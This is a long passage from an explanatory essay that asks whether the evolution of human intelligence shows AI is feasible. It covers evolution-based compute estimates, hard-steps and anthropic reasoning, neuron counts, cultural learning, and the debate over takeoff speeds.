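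Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning without requiring fast reflexes. Putting the evolving programs into robots would remove the need to simulate physics, but robots cannot operate faster than real time, so important evolutionary steps might take millions of years.

### Where natural selection wastes effort

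These totals measure what happened in nature, and an efficient search might need far less. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence often does not. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, few live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh these drawbacks. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to thinking, as when parasites and immune systems evolve in response to each other.

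Even where selection favours intelligence, evolution is an inefficient search. The same lethal mutations keep appearing, and the process makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A species can get stuck with a design that only a larger change would improve. Cotra adds that population size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need. Survival is also an unreliable test of intelligence, because a clever animal may die by chance, for example from a lightning strike.

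An engineer could use smaller populations, set a series of tests from easy to hard, and score each candidate on those tests alone. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computation such improvements would save, which nobody has been able to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom say the improvements could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. If the factor is 10²⁵, even their highest estimate drops to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which about 5,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips could supply. If it is 10⁵, the corrected lowest estimate is still 10²⁹ FLOP per second, which would require about 50 trillion of those chips.

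Cotra gave about a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer could train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. One reason for her confidence was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ operations, which by her estimate is less than a second's worth of evolution. If engineers could do no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

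### How training differs from evolution

AlphaStar did so well partly because its developers did not rely on random mutation. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, the method behind the small adjustments that training makes to a model's values, or weights. Let L be the model's error on some examples. For each weight wᵢ, the computer works out the slope ∂L/∂wᵢ, which is how fast the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. It then updates every weight by the rule

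wᵢ ← wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Weights that were pushing the error up go down, and the reverse. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding the slopes, computes all of them together for about three times the work of running the model once, even if there are a billion weights.

An evolutionary algorithm gets much less information from each trial. It might change all billion weights at random and check whether the error fell, but the result would not show which changes had helped. The error also changes very little along almost every random direction. With N weights, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/√N of the steepest slope, or roughly 1/30,000 for a billion weights. Natural selection has the same limitation. An animal's death does not show which of its genes was at fault, so selection can separate good genes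 from bad ones only by averaging over many lives.

Gradient descent also has limits, because it needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change and cannot add a new kind of component to the network. People choose the design, often by trial and error. Evolution can change anything heritable, including the overall plan of the brain, and needs only a difference in how many offspring survive. Reinforcement learning falls in between. The model may get only a single score for a long attempt, which is poor feedback, but training still uses gradients to calculate how each weight should change.

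The two processes also act on different things. Gradient descent directly sets the strengths of a network's connections. Natural selection changes genomes, which guide how brains grow, and those brains then learn. An animal's offspring do not inherit the connections it forms by learning.

### How much a genome can carry

A human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so each letter carries two bits and the whole genome about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list would need roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

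The genome has to contain compact rules for growing a brain, perhaps of the form "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type". Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He nevertheless thinks that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A foal, for instance, can stand within hours of birth, with very little time to practise. In his view, animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains, whereas artificial networks have needed enormous numbers of examples.

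A 2024 follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, describes learning as an inner loop and evolution as an outer loop, connected only by a small genome. The small size may be an advantage. A student allowed one index card in an exam will write down general principles, because last year's answers would not fit. Similarly, a small genome favours simple circuits that a brain can reuse and that still work when the environment changes.

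The bottleneck is somewhat encouraging for engineers, because the inherited part of the recipe for a human brain takes up less storage than many computer games. Cotra considered whether a model with as few adjustable values as the genome has bytes could be transformative, and estimated that training one would take about 3 × 10³³ operations. But a short recipe can still be very hard to find. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model soon, because they would have to understand how genes specify brains or invent something equally compact.

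### Whether training resembles evolution or childhood

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that training an AI model corresponds to the inner loop. Training and childhood learning both adjust connections in response to detailed experience, while evolution only shapes the machinery that does the learning. On this view, evolution is a poor guide to what training will do or what it will cost.

Estimates of the computation needed to build intelligence depend heavily on whether they are based on evolution or on a single lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure, performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. Cotra calls this the lifetime anchor, and it is 17 orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor.

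But a newborn's brain already has the structure that Zador describes, while a network usually starts with random weights. Training may have to supply both what evolution gave the child and what the child learns. The amount of experience that networks train on suggests this. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and that AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

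A trained model can also learn without any change to its weights. When OpenAI's Astra works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, it uses only what it has observed during that session. If that session is the counterpart of a lifetime, then training, which produced the ability to learn this way, looks more like evolution. Pope could answer that training still changes connections using detailed feedback, and that its efficiency depends on this. Each comparison seems only partly right, because training has to do some of evolution's work but does it with a much better method. According to the summary in *Bio Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is otherwise hostile to such estimates, also places the right figure for training somewhere between a childhood and the whole of evolution.

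### Comparing evolution with the models of 2026

Companies usually keep their training figures secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

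These models used no more than about a hundred times as much computation as the lifetime anchor. Cotra's evolution anchor is 10¹⁵ times larger than 10²⁶. The low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, converted to total operations, is also 10¹⁵ times larger than 10²⁶, or 10¹² times if one uses their printed lower figure. The high end is more than 10²⁵ times larger.

The models learned from text written by people who had evolved brains and thousands of years of culture behind them, so the difference in computation does not mean that engineers are now a quadrillion times more efficient than evolution. A model that reads a calculus textbook does not have to repeat the evolution of a brain capable of inventing calculus, or the work of inventing it. The 10²⁶ operations cover learning from the results of that earlier search, but not the search itself. They also leave out the work of the engineers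 who designed the network and the smaller experiments from which they learned how.

The comparison is also uneven because evolution produced bodies that can climb and brains that can control them on the energy in a few meals, while a language model mostly produces text and code. The figure for evolution measures how much computation animals happened to perform, which may be far more than the task required.

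In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated how much the training text matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a published collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the proportions may differ for large models. They also left out reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the recent gain in efficiency came from choosing and cleaning what people had written.

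Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many recent improvements in ability came from better algorithms and not just from more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Cotra's forecasts appear to have been too cautious about such progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective computation, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

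The Claude figures refute the view that useful, broadly capable AI requires a replay of evolution. They support the argument from problem difficulty by providing the kind of outside evidence about engineers that it needed. They give much less support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because producing intelligence from nothing could still take enormous resources, even though passing it on once it exists has turned out to take fairly few.

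### Evolution with a learned model as the source of mutations

Human text can also make evolutionary search more efficient. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs, using a language model to supply the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the basic loop. The system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. The language model takes some of the better programs and rewrites parts of them. An evaluator, usually written by the user, then scores the results and plays the role of natural selection.

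Suppose the problem is to pack as many equal circles as possible into a square. The user supplies a simple program that places the circles in rows and an evaluator that rejects overlaps and counts the circles. A random change to the program's text would nearly always stop it from running. A language model trained on a great deal of code might instead stagger the rows or add a step that moves the circles closer together. Using a model to propose changes removes much of the waste that Shulman and Bostrom found in natural selection, where the same lethal mutations keep recurring.

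The search could still settle too early on one mediocre idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how the system preserves variety. It can divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, or keep good programs of varying length and complexity, even if some score below the best one. Variety helps because a program that looks unpromising now may lead to a better one.

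*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, speed up matrix multiplication and improve circuit designs. The approach does not depend on DeepMind's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

AlphaEvolve starts with a language model that can already program, so it does not replay the evolution of intelligence on a small scale. It also needs someone to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used it for mathematics spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules, often because they noticed what they had left out only after seeing the first results. Counting circles in a square is easy to automate, but an engineer who wanted to evolve general intelligence would need an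 evaluator that could recognise it in programs far less capable than a person and tell which of two poor candidates was more promising.

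## Whether human evolution was luck

The evolutionary argument assumes that natural selection produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, and therefore that an engineer who reran evolution on a computer could expect a similar result. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is very weak evidence for this assumption.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Most planets with life may eventually produce intelligence, or workable designs for it may be so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever does. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers only see worlds that contain observers.

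The bias does not affect every trait. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it probably isn't absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, people would most likely be living on a planet without it. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however hard that was.

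If human evolution required extraordinary luck, estimates of the computation needed to replay it are far too low, because an engineer might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence is evidence of anything. The two leading positions give opposite answers about evolution. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

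The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) holds that you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Suppose that this group is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was only 10 in 1,000. Once you see that you are in one of those ten rooms, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

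Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. Tails would create a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. Seeing a low number then favours heads by the same factor, so you should end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

| | Odds before seeing the room number | Odds after seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
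|---|---|---|
| SSA | Even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | Even |

Shulman mentions collective betting as one motive for SIA. Suppose everyone bets a dollar on tails at even odds before seeing their number. A thousand people each win a dollar if the coin lands tails, and only ten each lose a dollar if it lands heads, so as a group they should take the bet. They would break even only at odds of 100 to 1, which are the odds SIA gives for tails. Someone who prefers SSA can reply that tails is no likelier than heads and that the group has more money at stake when the coin lands tails.

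Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or nearly impossible. Our existence is then no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to look at the details of Earth's history.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us as hard evolution would, so someone who began undecided between the two should now think easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the biological evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not hard. However, SIA does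 not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because it counts only observers who, like us, live on a planet where intelligence took billions of years to evolve and see no aliens in the sky. Such observers might be less common if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere.

Many people regard this as a reason to reject SIA. It answers a biological question with almost no biological evidence, and the same reasoning leads to stranger conclusions. Anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory on which every planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes". A defender can reply that infinite populations cause trouble for many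 principles of reasoning, but this doesn't address the copies on other planes, which are finite in number. If SIA is right, the possibility that human evolution was luck does little to weaken the evolutionary argument. The rest of this section assumes SSA, on which the answer depends on evidence.

### Intelligence outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees only that whatever human intelligence required evolved at least once among our ancestors. So when unrelated animals develop the same ability independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, the ability was probably not a fluke.

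Evolution has gone from something like a worm to complex learning several times. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since developed large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

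Birds and mammals might still have inherited the important parts of their brains from a shared ancestor. In mammals, much of perception and reasoning happens in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds have clusters of neurons instead. But in the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found that the wiring inside one of these clusters, the dorsal ventricular ridge, resembles that of the neocortex. In both, one kind of neuron receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and another sends the result to the rest of the brain. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit. Decades later Luis Puelles found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

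*Science* published three studies in February 2025 that bear on this dispute. For *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, to track when different neurons formed. The neurons that receive sensory signals form first in the chick's ridge, but form after other neurons in the mouse's neocortex. The last neurons to form in the mouse's neocortex combine signals, whereas the last to form in the corresponding part of the chick's ridge play no part in the sensory circuit. If birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, they would probably build it in a similar way, so Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that it evolved separately.

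A group at Heidelberg University compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They report that the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged in most of the regions they examined. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen signals, with mammals and reptiles. The third study found that chickens, mice and people also share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches of Columbia University credits Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum thinks the findings are closer to Karten's view.

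These results make it less likely that the circuit arose by luck, since it apparently evolved twice from different cells. They are less direct evidence about intelligence, because the experiments traced sensory circuits in chicks, not whatever lets a crow make a hook. The shared inhibitory neurons and DNA also mean that luck could have played a part in the common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago.

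Octopuses share a much older ancestor with us, a worm that already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. The worm may also have had less visible advantages. Even eyes, which seem to have evolved independently in many lineages and have very different anatomy, all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, and some of the same genes control their growth. Some obscure feature of the worm's nervous system could similarly have made later intelligence possible, and could have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. All these animals also shared the same luck in their surroundings. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs, for instance, created opportunities for both mammals and birds.

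Animal intelligence might also be of a kind that evolution cannot easily extend. A chess program beats every human player, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by improving its chess. If an octopus's brain is similarly limited, we can learn little about our own evolution from it. No other living species has reached the human level, which is some evidence that reaching it is hard. This evidence is weaker because the first species to get there may occupy the niche and drive its rivals to extinction, as people may have done to the Neanderthals.

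### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The Earth can support life of some kind for roughly 5.5 billion years, until the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable. Human intelligence appeared about 4.4 billion years into that period, with about 1.1 billion left. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that such timing is a sign of luck, although he then believed the Earth would last much longer.

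How fast life evolves has no obvious connection to how fast a star burns, so evolution could typically take almost any length of time to produce intelligence. Carter reasoned that if it typically took much less time than the life of the Sun, intelligence should have appeared on Earth much earlier than it did. It would be a strange coincidence if the two times were about equal. That leaves the possibility that evolution typically needs far longer than any planet stays habitable. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it while they are still habitable.

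Carter's explanation was that intelligence requires one or more hard steps, which are evolutionary changes that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking five locks in a row by trial and error within one hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the attempts that succeed. In a typical success, the first two locks take about 0.005 and 0.09 hours, and the other three take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The last three times are nearly the same, although the fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third. Even a lock that took a million years on average would open in a fraction of an hour in the successful attempts.

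The fossil record therefore cannot show how hard a hard step was, but it can suggest how many there were. A step that happens at a small constant rate λ has a chance of about λt of happening within a time t. If n such steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance that all of them are complete by time t is about

λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ/n!

where dividing by n! (the number of possible orders) reflects that only one order will do. We see only a planet that succeeded within its habitable time T, so we divide by the chance of finishing by T. The unknown rates cancel:

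P(finished by t, given finished by T) ≈ (t/T)ⁿ

For the Earth, t/T is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish as early as the Earth did. The table also shows the result using Carter's 1983 estimates that the Earth would be habitable for about ten billion years in total and that we were halfway through.

| Hard steps | Successful planets finishing as early as Earth | With Carter's 1983 figures |
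|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 25% |
| 4 | 41% | 6% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 7% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.0001% |

This is why Carter originally allowed only one or two hard steps and later writers have allowed more. With n hard steps, the average time left after the last one is T/(n + 1), which matches the 1.1 billion years Earth has left when n is 4. Seven steps would not be very surprising, but hundreds are practically impossible, so luck cannot have sped up evolution at every stage. Hard steps also tend to be far apart, so probably no more than one has happened since the first primates.

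The model can miss some kinds of luck. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear takes over, and only one design in a billion can develop into a human brain. Intelligence would then be very rare, yet the planets that had it would show no unusual delay. The model also assumes that evolution never loses a step it has made. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to include disasters that undo earlier progress. Shulman and Bostrom note that Carter's method may underestimate the number of hard steps if such disasters happen, though they expect the error to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

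### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead asked how hard four particular steps were: the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each step, they considered average waiting times from about five minutes, which is faster than bacteria divide, to 10¹⁹ years, and gave every tenfold range within these limits the same initial probability. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, and corrected for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which every step happened.

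They could use the dates to rule out very short average waiting times, since a step that took a billion years is unlikely to take a million on average. But they couldn't rule out very long ones, for the same reason that Hanson's hardest lock takes about as long to open as the other hard locks when all are opened in time. Using all four steps, they assigned more than 99.9% probability to rates that give intelligence less than a 1% chance of evolving within the Earth's habitable lifetime. They assigned 89% to rates that make the chance less than 10⁻²⁴, which would mean that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

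Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. Before considering any dates, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave an 82% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was below 1%, because they allowed for very long waiting times and required four steps in a row. They acknowledge that their upper limit on waiting times is arbitrary. To leave even a 10% probability that the chance is above one in ten, they would have to assume that no step takes longer than about 16 billion years on average. They think this would be unreasonably strict, since a step might need many rare features to come together at once. If it needed 80 specific features, each present half the time, the odds would be about one in 10²⁴. But natural selection often avoids such odds by building up useful features one at a time, and nobody knows whether it could do so for these steps.

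Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They give other explanations for why a step might seem to have happened only once, which is the usual reason for suspecting that it was hard. The first organism to make a breakthrough may prevent others from making it, for example by outcompeting any newcomer that tries to live the same way. It may also destroy the conditions that made the breakthrough possible. Early life could have done both, by consuming or outcompeting any new life and eventually by filling the air with oxygen, which would have prevented life from starting again.

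Or a step may have happened several times without leaving a trace. The ancestor of all plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same around 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know the step had happened twice.

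Mills and colleagues also have an answer to Carter's puzzle about timing. Oxygen levels have reliably been high enough for people only in about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Fire needs even more oxygen than people do. Intelligence may have appeared late because conditions did not allow it earlier, and then evolved fairly quickly once they did.

This undermines Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps, but doesn't show that the steps were easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last steps could not begin until there was enough oxygen. This made short waiting times more plausible, but they still found a probability of over 60% that intelligence had less than a one in 10¹² chance of arising. Mills and colleagues argue that oxygen was bound to accumulate once photosynthesis began producing it, but they accept that if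 its accumulation was unlikely, the hard steps were geological. They say they have not refuted Carter's model.

Astronomers may be able to narrow down how hard the early steps were. If they were easy, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen in their atmospheres, but hardly any should if photosynthesis was a hard step. Finding life that began independently of life on Earth would also rule out the longest estimates of how long life takes to begin.

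### What an engineer can skip

Some unlikely steps in evolution would make intelligent life rare on other planets without making AI harder to build. If the first living cell was a fluke that happens once in a trillion galaxies, intelligent life would be extremely rare, but AI would be no harder to build, because an engineer does not need a cell. Shulman makes the same point about multicellularity, which nobody has to design because we already have computers. Programs don't need oxygen in the atmosphere either.

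Luck of this kind also doesn't change how much computation it would take to replay evolution, because Shulman and Bostrom's estimate begins with nervous systems. Luck after that point would increase the amount. If only one in a million planets with worms went on to evolve people, an engineer who copied natural selection would need about a million attempts on average, and so a million times the computation.

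Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from the same wormlike ancestor, which makes such luck unlikely for most of the path to human intelligence. Luck could still have mattered at two points. The ancestor's neurons could have happened to be of a kind that could develop into much larger brains, though language models are some evidence against this, because they get broad abilities from artificial neurons far simpler than living ones. Luck could also have mattered in the step from animals like these to humans.

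Even if evolution was lucky in those places, the luck would matter only to engineers who had to find intelligence for themselves. Someone who emulated a brain would copy the result of that luck, and a language model learns from what people wrote. But if there was no hard step between animals and people, Shulman suggests that an AI as intelligent as a mouse or a chimpanzee might be followed, with little warning, by one as intelligent as a person.

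## Whether the human level is a special threshold

A machine could go from a chimpanzee's level to a person's with little warning only if a human-level mind is not much harder to build than a chimpanzee-level one. The gap looks large, since people have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. A natural explanation is that people have crossed some threshold that other animals have not.

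"Threshold" can mean three things here. A biological threshold would be a jump in the evolution of the brain that made people a new kind of thinker. A threshold of universality would be a point beyond which a mind can in principle understand anything that any mind can, so that later minds could improve only in speed or memory. A threshold of progress would be a level at which machines stop improving or improve much more slowly. One of these could exist without the others. Human brains may have evolved in a jump without becoming universal, and a shortage of training data, for example, could stall machines near the human level even if far better minds were possible.

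If machine progress stalled at the human level, Chalmers's extension premise would be false, since it holds that machines as intelligent as the average person will lead to machines more intelligent than the best one. If human intelligence is universal, the main doubt is about his amplification premise, because nothing could then be as far above people as people are above mice. A sudden jump in ability during human evolution would refute neither premise, though it might show how machines are likely to improve.

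### A large primate brain

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, so neuroscientists long looked for something else exceptional about the human brain. They usually pointed to its size relative to the body, since it is at least seven times as large as expected for a mammal of human size. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on this measure, even though gorillas do better on tests of cognition.

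The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons. Her laboratory turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in samples of it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that the relationship between brain weight and number of neurons differs among groups of mammals. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs 35 times as much. In primates, the neurons stay about the same size, so the brain weighs only 11 times as much. A rodent with a brain as heavy as a person's, about 1.5 kilograms, would have 12 billion neurons. A typical primate with a brain of that weight would have 93 billion, which is close to the human number of about 86 billion.

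By this count, the human brain is a large but otherwise ordinary primate brain. Even the cortex, the folded outer part that does much of the reasoning, is not unusually rich in neurons. It makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 16 billion neurons, fewer than the 25 billion the primate rule predicts.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later count of five women's brains, using the same technique, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. These figures do little to weaken Herculano-Houzel's conclusion, because none is much above what the rule predicts for a primate. But the rule is also based on small samples.

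People have far more neurons than other apes, but fewer than elephants. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, and predicts that people have the most of any animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, later found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, which leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex. People also have many more cortical neurons than the other apes. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees.

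A gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a person has about three times as many as a gorilla. Yet people keep gorillas in zoos, while gorillas have no comparable control over baboons. Herculano-Houzel suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability may grow exponentially with their number, and that there may even be a threshold above which they process information in a new way. Neuron counts alone cannot show whether this happened. The second tripling may have added about as much raw ability as the first, and something outside the brain may explain the rest of the gap between people and gorillas.

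The counts do help to explain why brains stopped growing where they did. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day whatever their size, so a human brain uses about 516 (a continuous 25 watts), or a quarter of the body's energy. Herculano-Houzel estimates that our ancestors added some 60 billion neurons, which would have needed another 360 kilocalories a day. An ape could hardly find that much extra food, but cooking may have supplied the energy by making food quicker to eat and digest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, mentions another limit in *The Problem* (2024). Babies with larger heads would need a wider birth canal, which would make it harder for their mothers to walk upright, but neither this limit nor the one on food applies to a data centre.

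### Better brains or accumulated knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues from the comparison with apes that small changes in a brain can bring enormous gains in power. The human brain evolved in the few million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and it kept the same basic design. The genetic changes may have been modest too. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the human brain is large mostly because the fast growth of the foetal brain continues into early infancy, which results from changes in the activity of a few genes that regulate this growth. Yudkowsky infers that intelligence does not become steeply harder to improve as it approaches the human level.

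The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are not especially clever on their own, but copy each other so faithfully that useful knowledge builds up over generations, until a group knows far more than any member could work out in a lifetime. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1861, whose leaders starved in the Australian interior after eating nardoo, a local plant, without the careful preparation that makes it safe. The people who lived there knew how to prepare it and ate it regularly. Henrich also describes tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at copying a solution that someone had shown them.

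Old skulls give this account some support. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull volume that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, about as many as people today. *Homo heidelbergensis* lived several hundred thousand years ago, but nobody built a city until the last ten thousand years, so a brain of modern size was evidently not enough to produce one. Yudkowsky could reply that the brain's wiring may have kept improving after its size stopped changing, which a skull would not show.

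Individual brains must matter to some extent, because a chimpanzee that grows up in a human family does not learn to talk. It is harder to tell whether our ancestors became better at thinking in general or only at learning from each other. Observing modern children may not settle this, because a trait in which people now stand out need not be what first set them apart, as the forum comment *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* warns. Chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but that does not mean they descend from unusually harmless wolves. Similarly, children may be good at absorbing knowledge because their ancestors already lived in groups where there was a lot to absorb, and the best learners had the most offspring.

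In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano combined the cultural account with a point about natural selection. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the result the "changing selection pressures argument". Evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing science or building a culture. A chimpanzee with a slight gift for engineering has no one to learn engineering from and no use for it. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at such things but that selection did not favour. When our ancestors began to live by tools and shared knowledge, selection started to favour these abilities, and the easy improvements came quickly. On this view, human abilities jumped because selection had a new target, so the jump is little evidence of how intelligence grows when the target stays the same.

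Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued about what this means for machines. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces their dispute to an earlier one between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In an essay that Yudkowsky answers passage by passage, Christiano says they disagree about the years before superintelligence, not about what happens once it exists. If Yudkowsky is right, a modest change in design or size could take a machine from not very useful to better than any person. Christiano thinks this unlikely because developers have been selecting for useful abilities all along. He expects that the machine equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be doing paid work, and that abilities will rise quickly but without a leap.

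Henrich's account suggests that a language model gets its version of the cultural leap when it trains on human text. It cannot get the same gain twice, because there is no second body of human knowledge to train on. Further progress would depend on new discoveries, which take work. But if people owe their power to faithful copying, machines have an advantage, because engineers can give every copy of a model exactly what one copy learned in training, while a human teacher has to start again with each pupil.

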